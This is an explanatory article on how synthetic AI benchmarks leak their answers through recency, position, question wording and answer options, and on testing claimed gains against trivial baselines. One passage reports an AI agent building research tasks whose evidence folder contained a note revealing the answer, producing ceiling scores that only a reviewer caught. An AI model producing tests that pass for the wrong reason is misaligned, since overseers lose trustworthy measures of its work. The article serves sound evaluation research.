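# How synthetic benchmarks leak their answers, and how to test gains against trivial baselines

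## How a synthetic benchmark is made and how its answers leak

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. In a synthetic benchmark, a program or language model, called the generator, writes the material, the questions and the correct answers. Generators are cheap, and they can produce new questions once old ones have appeared in training data. Nobody has to label the answers, because each answer is set before its question is written. Many recent synthetic benchmarks test memory. A software agent that talks to one user for months accumulates thousands of messages, and the benchmark tests whether the agent can find what the user told it and distinguish facts that still hold from those that later messages replaced.

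The rules a generator follows leave regularities in the text that can reveal the answers. If the correct fact is always in the last message, for example, a ten-line program that returns that message gets full marks, and so does an expensive memory system that has learned to do the same thing.

### From hidden state to gold answer

A generator first draws a set of facts, called the hidden state. It writes statements that express those facts, chooses a question, and computes the gold answer (the answer the benchmark scores as correct) by applying a fixed function to the hidden state. The order of the steps varies, but the function always takes the facts as input, never the finished text.

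*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The hidden state is a list of dated events, each paired with a fact in symbolic form. In March, someone books a lodge in Halewick for Trip-Grus, one of three business trips by an employee named Vera. In July, a new record replaces that booking with a hotel in Corby. Other records place Halewick abroad and Corby in Vera's home country. The question is how many of Vera's 2026 business trips go outside that country, as of a given cutoff date. Fixed rules take the latest version of each booking known at the cutoff, look up the country of each destination, and count those that differ from Vera's own. The answer is three at the end of June and two in August, even though the July record doesn't mention a count.

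The program writes the text last, turning each event into a short record. It invents every place name so that a model cannot answer from general knowledge. It also adds distractors that don't affect the answers, such as a chat message saying that Vera is abroad more than at her desk. The full benchmark has 4,692 events and 1,503 questions.

A language model can write the text instead. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) uses a seeded script to draw the facts of a fictional user's life, each with the dates when it starts and stops being true. A language model then writes a chat or an email for each event, a checker confirms that every planted fact appears in the text, and templates fill in the questions from the script. In older memory benchmarks, a model wrote the conversation first, and the builders extracted the answers afterwards. Spencer cites an audit of LoCoMo, one of the best known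 of these benchmarks, that found serious errors in the answers to 99 of its 1,540 questions.

Drawing the facts first guards against many errors of that sort, but it does not prevent clues to the answers. Spencer gave a model the complete text and 220 generated questions, and it answered 215 correctly. This shows that the text supports nearly all the answers, but not how many easier routes lead to them. As Spencer points out, a model with the whole text may succeed through an accidental shortcut.

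### Cues, shortcuts and trivial baselines

A cue is an easily computed feature of the input that predicts the gold answer better than chance, such as a statement's place in the history or a word in the question. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding such features in text classification data, defines an attribute *a* as an artifact for the answer *y* if P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the odds of the answer. Cues are properties of the data, and a trained model may rely on some of them and ignore the rest. A shortcut is a system's way of answering that uses a cue in place of the ability the test should measure.

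*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a stricter definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the system is in use. This is a little too strict for synthetic benchmarks. If the gold answer is a fixed function of the statements, the cue adds no information to the full set of statements and only makes the answer easier to find. The contrast between training and use still applies, though. A generator normally writes training and test questions by the same rules, so the cue works on both, and a held-out test set doesn't reveal that the system relies on it. The system starts to fail when it is given text from another source.

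A trivial baseline is a simple rule or small model that plainly lacks the tested ability, which researchers run to see how well it scores. One common form withholds part of the input, such as the picture that a question is about. If accuracy is still high, a model can solve the dataset at least partly through unintended patterns, according to *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). Simple methods often do better than one would guess. On the shorter of Spencer's two sets of histories, a model with no memory of the user got 125 of 825 answers right. Gao and colleagues tested one answering model with several sources of information. Its answers were correct 58.28% of the time with BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, and between 30.41% and 48.30% of the time with four dedicated memory systems.

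These comparisons matter because a paper about a new system usually credits the system's gain to a particular part of it, the mechanism. If a rule without the mechanism gets the same score, the score isn't evidence that the mechanism caused the gain.

Synthetic benchmarks are older than language models. In the 1990s researchers tested recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, on tasks that required holding a piece of information across a long stretch of noise. In *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996) tried random guessing. They set all the network's weights at random, checked whether it correctly classified 100 training sequences, and started again if it did not. On the "2-sequence problem", where the first of 500 to 600 elements determines the class, guessing took 718 trials on average, against 2,900 and 6,400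 for the best published methods. The related "latch problem", with three weights to guess, took 22 trials. On one simple artificial grammar, guessing needed 182 trials where earlier networks had needed 23,000 to 46,000 sequences. Their conference paper *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996) repeated the point before turning to a task that guessing could not solve. A later chapter, *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* by Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), qualified these results. Bengio's original experiments had used a harder version of the 2-sequence problem, in which three elements determine the class, and guessing needed about 68,000 trials to solve it. The chapter still recommends guessing as a routine first test, since a task that guessing solves quickly is not a convincing benchmark for that kind of network.

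### Scoring a ranked list

Many memory benchmarks score a ranked list of retrieved messages instead of a written answer. Recall@k is the share of the right messages that appear in the top k results, averaged over all questions. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all questions of one divided by the rank of the first right message. Suppose a system faces three questions. The first has one right message, at rank 1. The second has one, at rank 4. The third has two, at ranks 2 and 12. Recall@10 is then (1 + 1 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.83, and MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.58.

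MRR can rise while Recall@10 stays the same. *ConvMemory v2* (Pan, 2026) describes a model that reorders only the ten messages an earlier model ranked highest. Reordering them cannot change Recall@10, which stays at 0.7798 on LoCoMo, while MRR rises from 0.5824 to 0.6560.

For facts that change over time, Recall@10 can be nearly useless. Suppose a history holds five statements about where a person lives, and only the newest is right. A retriever that returns all five gets a Recall@10 of 1 even if it puts them in random order. With random ordering, its MRR averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 0.46, so an MRR of 0.5 is barely better than shuffling.

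### The best score a cue allows

How much can a cue give away? Let F be the feature that a rule may use. For each value f the rule has to commit to one answer, and it can do no better than the most probable answer given f. Its best possible accuracy is therefore

A(F) = Σ_f P(f) · max_a P(a | f),

the average, over the values of F, of the largest P(answer given f). Work on information security uses the same quantity. In *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) it is the chance that an attacker who has observed a system's output guesses a secret in one try. One measure of leakage is the excess of that chance over max_a P(a), the success rate of an attacker who has observed nothing.

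For example, suppose "yes" is the right answer to half the questions on a yes-or-no test. One question in five contains a certain word, and "yes" is right for 90% of those. It is right for only 40% of the rest, so "no" is the better guess there, at 60%. The best rule that looks only for the word answers "yes" when the word is present and "no" otherwise, and it scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. Blind guessing scores 0.50, so the leak from this word adds 0.16.

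A high A(F) is a fault when F plainly leaves out what the test should measure. But if F is the entire input, and the text determines the gold answer, A(F) is 1 even for a good benchmark. In practice, people rarely compute A(F). They run a particular rule on F, and that rule's score is only a lower bound on A(F), because a better rule might predict more answers correctly from the same feature.

The extreme case is collapse: the function that defines the gold answer is itself a trivial rule. Counting Vera's trips abroad takes a lookup for each trip, a comparison and a sum. Ask instead where Trip-Grus goes now, and the function shrinks to "take the newest booking for that trip". Published tests come close to this, and on the questions about conflicting facts in MemoryAgentBench a newest-statement rule gets 80.25% right, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable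 Gold?*

Applying such a rule requires knowing which statements concern the trip. The symbolic records already identify them, but a system that works from chat messages must recognise them itself. So when the rule scores 100%, the test doesn't require reasoning about time, though it may still be a real test of reading.

### A home city that changes

A person lives in n different cities over n periods, and the history has one dated statement per period. If every question asks where the person lives now, the newest statement answers them all. Suppose the builder notices, and makes a share p of the questions ask about a period drawn at random from the n, the current one included. These are as-of questions: they ask what was true at a stated date. The newest-statement rule still gets every "now" question right. On a dated question it is right only if the draw happens to land on the current period,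 which has probability 1/n. Its score is

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (1/n) = 1 − p + p/n.

With n = 5 and p = 0.4, that comes to 0.68. A rule that reads the date in the question and returns the statement for that period scores 1.

No rule that ignores the date can beat 0.68. Without the date, the newest statement is right with probability 0.68 and each of the four older ones with probability 0.08, so the formula for A(F) picks the newest every time. Knowing which questions carry a date does not help, since all five cities are equally likely on those. Lengthening the history lowers the rule's score only slightly, towards 1 − p (here 0.60) as n grows. Asking more dated questions lowers it much further. At p = 0.8, with five cities, the rule scores 0.36.

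Suppose a memory system with an elaborate mechanism for handling time scores 0.68 on this test. Several very different systems would get the same score.

| Way of answering | "Now" questions (60%) | Dated, current period (8%) | Dated, earlier period (32%) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest statement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Equally good at everything | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
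| Perfect with dates, weak on "now" | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Reads the date in the question | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is no evidence that the mechanism works, because a rule that always picks the newest statement does just as well. But it doesn't prove that the system is following that rule either. Checking this requires looking separately at the questions about earlier periods, where the rule scores zero.

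A total above 0.68 is more informative. A system that scores 0.80 must have answered at least 0.12 / 0.32 = 37.5% of the earlier-period questions correctly, because perfect answers to all the other questions yield only 0.68. This rules out pure reliance on the newest statement, but not the possibility that the correct answers came from simply matching the date in the question to the date on a statement, rather than from the mechanism. Small leads over the newest-statement rule mean little, because with 500 questions the standard error of a score near 0.68 is about two points. A system at 0.70 has therefore not clearly beaten the rule.

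### Recency, position and oracle-equivalent detectors

*ConvMemory* (Pan, 2026) describes a small model that reorders retrieved messages, along with a long series of internal synthetic benchmarks, numbered roughly v0.52 to v1.42, used during its development. In each iteration, a trivial baseline turned out to recover the gold answer. Some baselines relied on recency. Others relied on position being equal to time, meaning that statements are stored in the order of the events, so a rule can use their position and ignore their content. The third kind was the oracle-equivalent detector, a trained classifier or fixed rule that recovers the same field or label the generator used to define the gold answer. Even for V142, which Pan considers the cleanest version, the report has to separate questions with a date from questions without one, because a hand-written rule that uses the date in the question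 produces the gain on the dated questions.

Pan says the answers leak because the process that creates the questions also creates an oracle that a trivial baseline can exploit. Pan therefore asks researchers to check every gain on a synthetic memory test against a recency baseline, a position baseline and an oracle detector before they attribute the gain to a mechanism.

The home-city test shows why one of these checks is not enough. While the store keeps the statements in date order, the newest statement is also the last in the list, so the recency and position rules both score 0.68. Shuffling the store lowers the position rule's score to 0.20, because the last statement is now a random one of the five. The recency rule uses the dates on the statements, so it still scores 0.68, and the date-reading rule still scores 1. A builder who had tried only the position rule would think the shuffle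 had fixed the benchmark.

The ConvMemory series is one person's account of one line of work, and the report gives no scores for the discarded versions, so it is hard to tell how bad each leak was or whether another builder would have avoided it. The explanation seems sound up to a point. If a question is answerable, the text has to contain whatever the gold function uses, but whether a simple rule can pick it up depends on the function. Vera's count depends on nine of the eleven records together, and it is not obvious what simple rule would produce it, whereas the current destination of Trip-Grus depends on one record. The risk of a leak is probably greatest when the gold answer depends on a single field, such as a date or a flag that marks a statement as current.

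After Pan's claim that ConvMemory exploits the order of events failed an ablation (a test that removes one part and retrains the system), Pan changed practice. The software released with *ConvMemory v2* rejects any input that contains fields such as "is_latest" or "is_stale". Pan's next report, *ConvMemory v3* (2026), introduces a model that detects replaced facts, and it lists the score of a position rule beside the model's. The test has 173 groups of decisions, and a group counts as correct only if every decision in it is correct. The model gets 98.8% and the position rule 78.6%. On the 37 groups where the rule fails, the model gets 96.2%. Most of the evidence that the model does something the position rule cannot comes from those 37 groups, and readers could not have seen this from a table that left out the rule.

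## Clues in the question text and in how often each answer is correct

A rule that picks the newest statement still has to read the history. A simpler rule answers from the question alone or gives the same answer every time. Neither should score well on a memory test. When one does, the reason is usually how the generator chose its facts and questions.

### How a question comes to predict its answer

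Uneven sampling is the simplest cause. Suppose a language model invents the people for the home-city test and gives a quarter of them Portuguese names. It puts 60% of that quarter in Lisbon and spreads everyone else evenly over ten other cities. Answering "Lisbon" to every question then scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, compared with 0.09 if all eleven cities were equally common. A rule that uses the name in the question can answer "Lisbon" for the Portuguese names and any one of the other cities for the rest. It scores 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225 without using the history.

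Templates make such links easier to learn. If all counting questions have the same wording except for the name of an object, only that name can be linked to the answer, and the same few names recur often. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from two template-based benchmarks. The figures here come from its October 2026 revision. VSI-Bench's questions are about the layout of rooms in real videos, and a program writes most of them from annotations of the scenes. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, some questions are about which of two objects in a picture is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions about them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 questions about them.

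Real questions can be concentrated on a few answers even more than generated ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions about a university faculty's web pages with 165 questions from its students. A rule that always returns the five most requested pages finds the right page for 23.3% of the generated questions and 54.5% of the students' questions. Three retrieval systems found it for 82.0% to 89.6% of the generated questions but only 52.7% to 54.5% of the students', which is no better than the rule. The rule had a slight advantage, since its five pages seem to come from counting the same questions it answers. Still, the comparison is a good reason to calculate how well the most frequent answers score on any test set, whether its questions are generated or real.

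### Removing the question or the passage

Counting how often each answer is correct catches only the crudest skew. Researchers test what a model could do with the wording of a question by running a partial-input baseline, which withholds part of each example. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this for five datasets in which each example has a passage, a question and an answer. They corrupted the data so that they would not have to change the design of the neural networks. They made the questions uninformative by assigning them at random, while leaving each passage with its own answer. They randomised the passages too, but where the network had to pick its answer out of the passage, they wrote gibberish and scattered the candidate answers through it.

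One of the five datasets was bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that Weston and colleagues published in 2016. Templates generate its short stories and questions from a vocabulary of 150 words. Kaushik and Lipton used the original and corrupted versions to train a key-value memory network, which stores the sentences of a passage and looks them up. These are its scores on seven of the tasks.

| bAbI task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
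| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 3 | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| 7 | 94% | 48% | 85% |
| 13 | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| 16 | 48% | 26% | 47% |
| 18 | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| 20 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Task 2 is supposed to require combining two facts from the story, but the network answered 86% of the questions correctly without seeing them. Kaushik and Lipton don't identify the cue, but the story itself could give away the question. If someone carries the story's only object through three rooms and puts it down, the question is likely to be where the object is. In Task 18, the question gives away the answer. It asks about the sizes of things, and if the generator gave the same things the same sizes in every story, a model could answer without reading the story.

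By Kaushik and Lipton's count, the passage-only network passed 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, including task 14, where the rounded score is exactly 50%. But on task 18, where the answer is yes or no, its 53% is hardly better than tossing a coin. On tasks 3 and 16 it matched or beat the full network, but mainly because the full network did badly. A network that has the question can always learn to ignore it, so the full network's 21-point deficit on task 3 suggests that it was poorly trained. Tasks 13 and 20 are stronger evidence of leakage, because the full network did well on them and removing the question did not lower the score.

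Models given only the question or only the passage did poorly on SQuAD, a dataset of over 100,000 questions written by crowdworkers. A stronger network scored 79.1 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, when it had both, but 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with only the passage. The low scores are partly due to the format, since the answer is a stretch of the passage and a model without the passage has nothing to select from. They are probably also due to people asking many different questions about the same material, which makes any one answer hard to predict from the passage alone.

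Kaushik and Lipton recommend reporting both baselines in papers that introduce new datasets or new systems. Many systems at the time had elaborate components for matching a question against a passage. If such a system gains three points and nobody has run the passage-only version, the gain could come from better matching or from better guessing of which answers go with which passages. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that publishing incentives discourage this reporting, because a dataset paper may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out unflattering baseline results.

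The bAbI tasks are still in use. *BABILong* (2024) hides their sentences in long stretches of irrelevant text to test how much of a long input a language model can use. *Voltic* (2026) tests a recurrent memory on the first three BABILong tasks. On the original bAbI versions of those tasks, the passage-only network got 53%, 86% and 60%. A large model that has never trained on bAbI may not have learned the cues, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they would be worth measuring again for any model that has trained on it. New examples from the same generator contain the same cues, even though *BABILong* describes generated benchmarks as immune to contamination, where test questions turn up in training data.

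### What a model already knows and what it could learn

The usual partial-input test today is a zero-shot blind test, which involves no training. Researchers take a finished model, withhold the picture, video or conversation, and ask the questions anyway. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes one for memory agents. The prompt tells the model that it has no conversation history, asks it to try from general knowledge, and gives it a sentence to use if it can't answer. Letting the model decline makes the test worse at finding leaks, because the model might have guessed correctly.

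In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on three video benchmarks without showing them the videos. On VideoMME, where random choice gets 25%, the models scored between 45.2% and 58.2%. The paper groups the reasons for such scores into four kinds. The wording of a question can give the answer away. For example, when asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful". General knowledge can also be enough, as with a question about what a person climbing down a cliff relies on, where the answer is a rope. A model can also eliminate implausible options, or guess what a typical video would show and happen to be right.

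All four depend on what the model has already learned, and none would lead it to guess that the usual count in VSI-Bench is two, or that books are nearly always closer than whatever they appear with. A model can learn these patterns only from the benchmark's own answers or from other data made by the same generator, so a zero-shot test can miss severe leaks.

Brown and colleagues propose that benchmark builders find such leaks before release by training on the test set, in a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test. It adapts cross-validation, a standard way of estimating how well a model predicts data it hasn't trained on:

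1. Split the questions at random into k groups, or folds. Brown and colleagues use five.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and gold answers of four folds, without any pictures or videos.
3. Let the trained model answer the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice question, its score is the probability it gave to the gold answer. For a numerical one, the score depends on how close its number came.
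4. Start again from the original model and hold out another fold, until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. The average is the stress-test score.
5. Score the original, untrained model on the same questions by the same rules, and subtract.

Because the model's prior knowledge contributes to both scores, subtracting one from the other roughly cancels it out and leaves what the model learned from the other folds. The model is Qwen2-7B, which is small by current standards. The procedure takes 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

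| Benchmark | Before training | After training on other folds | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding the scores.)

The two benchmarks built from templates leak the most. In contrast, training on the other folds of MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, helps Qwen2-7B little. Its score changes by −0.7 points, or by +5.4 points if one counts only whether the model's top choice is right. OpenAI's GPT-4o still answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so success without images seems to come mostly from what models learned before the test.

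MMStar is a control because its builders had already removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the images. Before training, Qwen2-7B scores 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores are about chance, so judging by them alone, the benchmarks would look equally sound. Training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

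The gain on VSI-Bench barely changes when Brown and colleagues repeat the run, and it falls only to 17.0 points when they keep all questions about one scene in the same fold, so the model is not mainly recognising scenes. The gain on CV-Bench varies more, from about 13 to 18 points depending on the run and the folds. Many of the untrained model's answers on CV-Bench begin with a word instead of an option letter. Counting those as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would come from learning the answer format. A small gain is only a lower bound on how much a benchmark leaks, and a text-only test cannot detect cues in the images.

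### Finding the cue with a random forest

A trained language model's score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Brown and colleagues therefore also run the test with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its inputs are features they chose by hand, such as the object a question names, the number of options, and the average answer for that object in the training folds. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. It scores 43.0% on VSI-Bench overall, compared with 34.0% for a baseline that uses only the frequency of answers within each question type.

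The questions about object size gave the clearest result. They ask for the longest dimension of an object in centimetres, and the forest scores 61.4%, against 29.9% for the frequency baseline. Splits on one feature, the average size of the object's category on a logarithmic scale, account for almost all the forest's reduction in error (an importance of 0.968 out of 1). Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a guess of 90 will be about right. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so estimating their size requires looking at the object.

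An audit like this can itself leak answers. For example, one feature might be how often the gold answer to a question occurs with its pair of objects. Computing this feature requires looking up the gold answer, so the forest would appear to find a cue in any benchmark. Brown and colleagues left out several features of this sort. To detect such features, they shuffle the gold answers of the held-out fold and recompute its features. If any value changes, that feature depends on an answer the forest shouldn't have.

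People can guess the size of a dishwasher without seeing it, so it is debatable whether a benchmark is at fault when a model can do the same. Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the picture unnecessary as a shortcut, whatever its source, and let the benchmark's builder decide whether to rewrite the question or accept the bias. That seems right for a test of vision, though the knowledge would be useful to a robot in a kitchen. There is less room for argument with memory benchmarks about fictional people, where a question-only model that clearly beats blind guessing has learned something about the generator.

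### When fine-tuning mostly teaches the generator

The stress test gives its model gold answers from the test set, which no honest competitor would use. But a competitor can legitimately get much the same information by training on data from the same generator. Brown and colleagues used the templates of VSI-Bench to make 10,000 training questions about different rooms. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model that answers questions about videos, on these questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1, a gain of 20.4 points. When they tested the model without the videos, its score rose from 25.9 before fine-tuning to 44.7 after, a gain of 18.8 points.

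The second pair of numbers removes most of the support for the 20-point improvement in spatial reasoning that a paper could claim from the first pair alone. Having the video raised the model's score by 10.8 points before fine-tuning and 12.4 points after, an increase of 1.6 points. Better vision didn't necessarily contribute exactly 1.6 of the 20.4 points gained, since a model may well use the video on questions it could also have guessed. But a model that had learned nothing new about video could have produced most of the gain, so the higher score is weak evidence that this model learned to use video better.

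The builders might have prevented this by filtering out the questions that a model answers correctly blind. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) tried this in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, using questions about short clips of people handling objects. Each question asks which description fits the clip, and the options come from action templates that differ only in what happens over time, such as moving something left or moving it right. The researchers asked the untrained model each training and test question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and removed every question it got right all three times. On the remaining test questions, the model got 19.3% without the video, which is below chance.

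They then fine-tuned the model on the filtered training questions, and its score without the video rose to 49.8%. The filter had missed the link between the wording of the options and the right answer because the model had not yet learned it. The effect appeared after the first pass through the data and with as few as 1,000 training questions. Shin and colleagues found it in all seven video models they tried.

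With the video, the score rose too, from 49.1% to 89.6%. The advantage from watching grew from 29.8 points to 39.8, so the model learned to use the video better as well as learning the shortcut. On the Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and with options that don't come from templates, the score with video was 61.1% both before and after fine-tuning, while the score without video rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. Some of that rise may be an effect of the filter. Questions selected because one model fails on them will be easier for any model that guesses differently, which moves its score back towards chance. This can't explain the 49.8% without video on the original questions, which is far above chance, but it makes the Perception Test result harder to interpret. The unchanged score with video is stronger evidence, since it means the 40-point gain did not carry over to questions created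 in a different way.

### Testing one word at a time

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a simpler test that identifies the individual words that leak. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input should say anything about the answer. On a balanced yes-or-no test, for example, the answer should be "no" half the time whichever word one looks at. For each word, the test asks whether the observed share is further from that than luck would explain:

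z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those cases with a given answer, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the answer. The denominator is the standard error, so z is the number of standard errors between p̂ and p₀.

In an invented test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, half have the answer "no". The word "still" appears in 400 questions ("Does Vera still live in Halewick?"), and 240 of these have the answer "no". Its p̂ is 0.60, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z is 0.10/0.025 = 4.0. The word "formerly" appears in 10 questions, 9 of which have the answer "no". Its p̂ is higher, at 0.90, but the standard error is 0.158, so z is only 2.5.

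A single test at the 1% level requires a z of 2.33, and both words would pass. But a builder who tests 150 words at that level should expect one or two false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of tests, which raises the required z to about 3.8, so only "still" passes. Ranking words by p̂ alone, as some earlier work in effect did, would have put "formerly" first.

The z-statistic measures how certain it is that a link is real, but a real link may barely help in guessing the answer. A rule that answers "no" when a question contains "still" and "yes" otherwise gets 240 of the 400 questions with "still" right and 1,840 of the other 3,600, or 52.0% overall, which is two points above blind guessing. Builders need z to decide whether a cue is real and the rule's score to decide whether it matters.

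Gardner and colleagues also show why a bigger dataset doesn't help. They imagine a person who writes unbiased questions but throws away a fraction r of those that combine a certain word with a certain answer. Among the remaining questions with that word, the other answer has a share of 1/(2 − r). Throwing away a third of the "yes" questions with "still" gives "no" a share of 1/(2 − 1/3) = 0.60, as in the example. With four times as many questions, the share stays at 0.60 and z doubles to 8. This is only a rough model of bias in human writers, but it literally describes a generator that discards questions when they fail some check, and the check may well reject one answer more often than the other.

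On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words against a p₀ of 1/3 and found that a very large number exceeded the corrected threshold. Models learn these links between words and labels. When the researchers gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its whole input, the probability it assigned to a label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words with a high z for that label than for words with a low z.

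Combinations of words can also leak the answer. If "still" goes with "no" in questions about jobs and with "yes" in questions about homes, the two associations can cancel and leave z for "still" at zero, but a model that reads the whole question can learn the rule. Detecting this kind of leak requires something like the stress test.

### Verdicts written into the evidence

Language models that write whole benchmarks can leak answers more bluntly. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design sets of research tasks, run other models on them, and revise them over ten rounds. The agent ran on Muse Spark 1.1, which also reviewed the results in a separate role. One set of tasks was meant to test whether a solver is too charitable when it judges a reply to a criticism. The agent gave solvers a folder of evidence that, by the agent's own instructions, should have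 held neutral tables and figures, but one file included a note that a table left out two models "as requested". The note pointed to the answer, because solvers were supposed to work out whether the reply had left something out.

The agent predicted in its specification that simple solvers would score below 0.6, but they scored at the ceiling. Li and colleagues point out that a leaked answer key and an easy task produce the same score, so nobody could tell from the score which had happened. The reviewer found the note by reading the files. In the run without human guidance, Muse Spark scored 100 in each of the first three rounds, and only the reviews distinguished them. The first version failed all five quality criteria, and the third failed two.

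A question-only baseline would have missed this leak because the note was in the evidence. The passage-only test that Kaushik and Lipton ran on bAbI is a closer fit. A builder could keep the evidence folder, remove the criticism the reply is supposed to answer, and see whether solvers still reach the right verdict. They could also delete every sentence of commentary from the folder and see whether the score drops. Either check would usefully supplement the reviews, since a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the same things.

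## Clues in the wrong answer options

Benchmark generators usually produce the right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in different ways. If the difference is detectable, a solver can pick the right answer without reading the question. Researchers test for this by running a partial-input baseline, in which a system receives only the answer options.

### RAVEN and the vote on attributes

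RAVEN is a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles from 2019, modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The solver must work out the rules governing the rows and pick the missing figure from eight options. The generator made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the correct figure, such as its shape, size or colour.

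Here is an invented option set built that way:

| Option | Size | Colour | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | large | red | square |
| B | small | red | triangle |
| C | large | blue | triangle |
| D | large | red | triangle |
| E | large | green | triangle |
| F | medium | red | triangle |
| G | large | red | circle |
| H | large | yellow | triangle |

Six of the eight figures are large, five are red and six are triangles. Only D is all three, and D is the answer. Voting for the most common value of each attribute works because each wrong option differs from the right one in only one attribute. If m wrong options change the colour, the correct colour still appears 8 − m times, and the vote on colour fails only if some wrong colour appears at least as often. That would happen, for instance, if all seven wrong options changed only the colour.

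In the 2021 paper *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu and colleagues showed that RAVEN's answer options contain clues to the correct one. Neural networks trained on the options alone scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. These networks never saw the grid, so they couldn't have learned the rules that govern its rows. A high score on RAVEN is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned those rules.

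The repaired version, I-RAVEN, builds the options by repeated doubling. The generator starts with the large red triangle, picks an attribute and one alternative value, and adds a copy with that value, say a large red square. It then adds small copies of both figures, and finally blue copies of all four. Of the eight options, four are large and four small, four are red and four blue, and four are triangles and four squares, so every vote is a tie. Each option also differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two, and from one in all three. The pattern of differences therefore doesn't reveal the starting figure, and the options-only networks fell to about chance on I-RAVEN.

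The repair changes how much partial knowledge helps. A solver that has worked out only the shape is left with four options in I-RAVEN but six in the set above. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, even for a solver that never uses the vote.

### Edited captions

Tests of how well models relate pictures to sentences also often create wrong answers by editing the right one. The model sees a picture and must choose between a true caption and an altered one. In the ARO benchmark, one such pair is "The boy is playing in the park" and "The park is playing in the boy". The second caption makes no sense, so the right answer is clear without the picture.

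*SugarCrepe* (2023) introduced a repaired test of this kind, also called SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote more natural wrong captions, and the builders then selected examples so that a grammar model and a common-sense model would no longer tend to score the true caption higher. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, and found that true and wrong captions still differed in length and in the probability a language model assigns them.

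Their simplest rule picks the caption to which LLaMA2-13B, a text-only model, assigns the higher probability. The log-probability of a caption is a sum with one term per token (a word or piece of a word):

log P(C) = Σ_i log P(c_i | c_1, …, c_{i−1}).

Each term is zero or negative, so longer captions tend to have lower totals. A variant divides the total by the number of tokens. The table gives accuracy on four of SugarCrepe's seven parts and the average over all seven. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, is the only one that takes the picture as input.

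| Way of choosing | Attribute added | Object added | Object replaced | Objects swapped | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, with the picture | 68.2 | 77.2 | 90.9 | 61.4 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA2, total | 93.6 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA2, per token | 51.6 | 16.3 | 43.2 | 65.9 | 52.5 |
| Caption writer, no picture | 99.3 | 97.8 | 71.6 | 74.4 | 82.4 |

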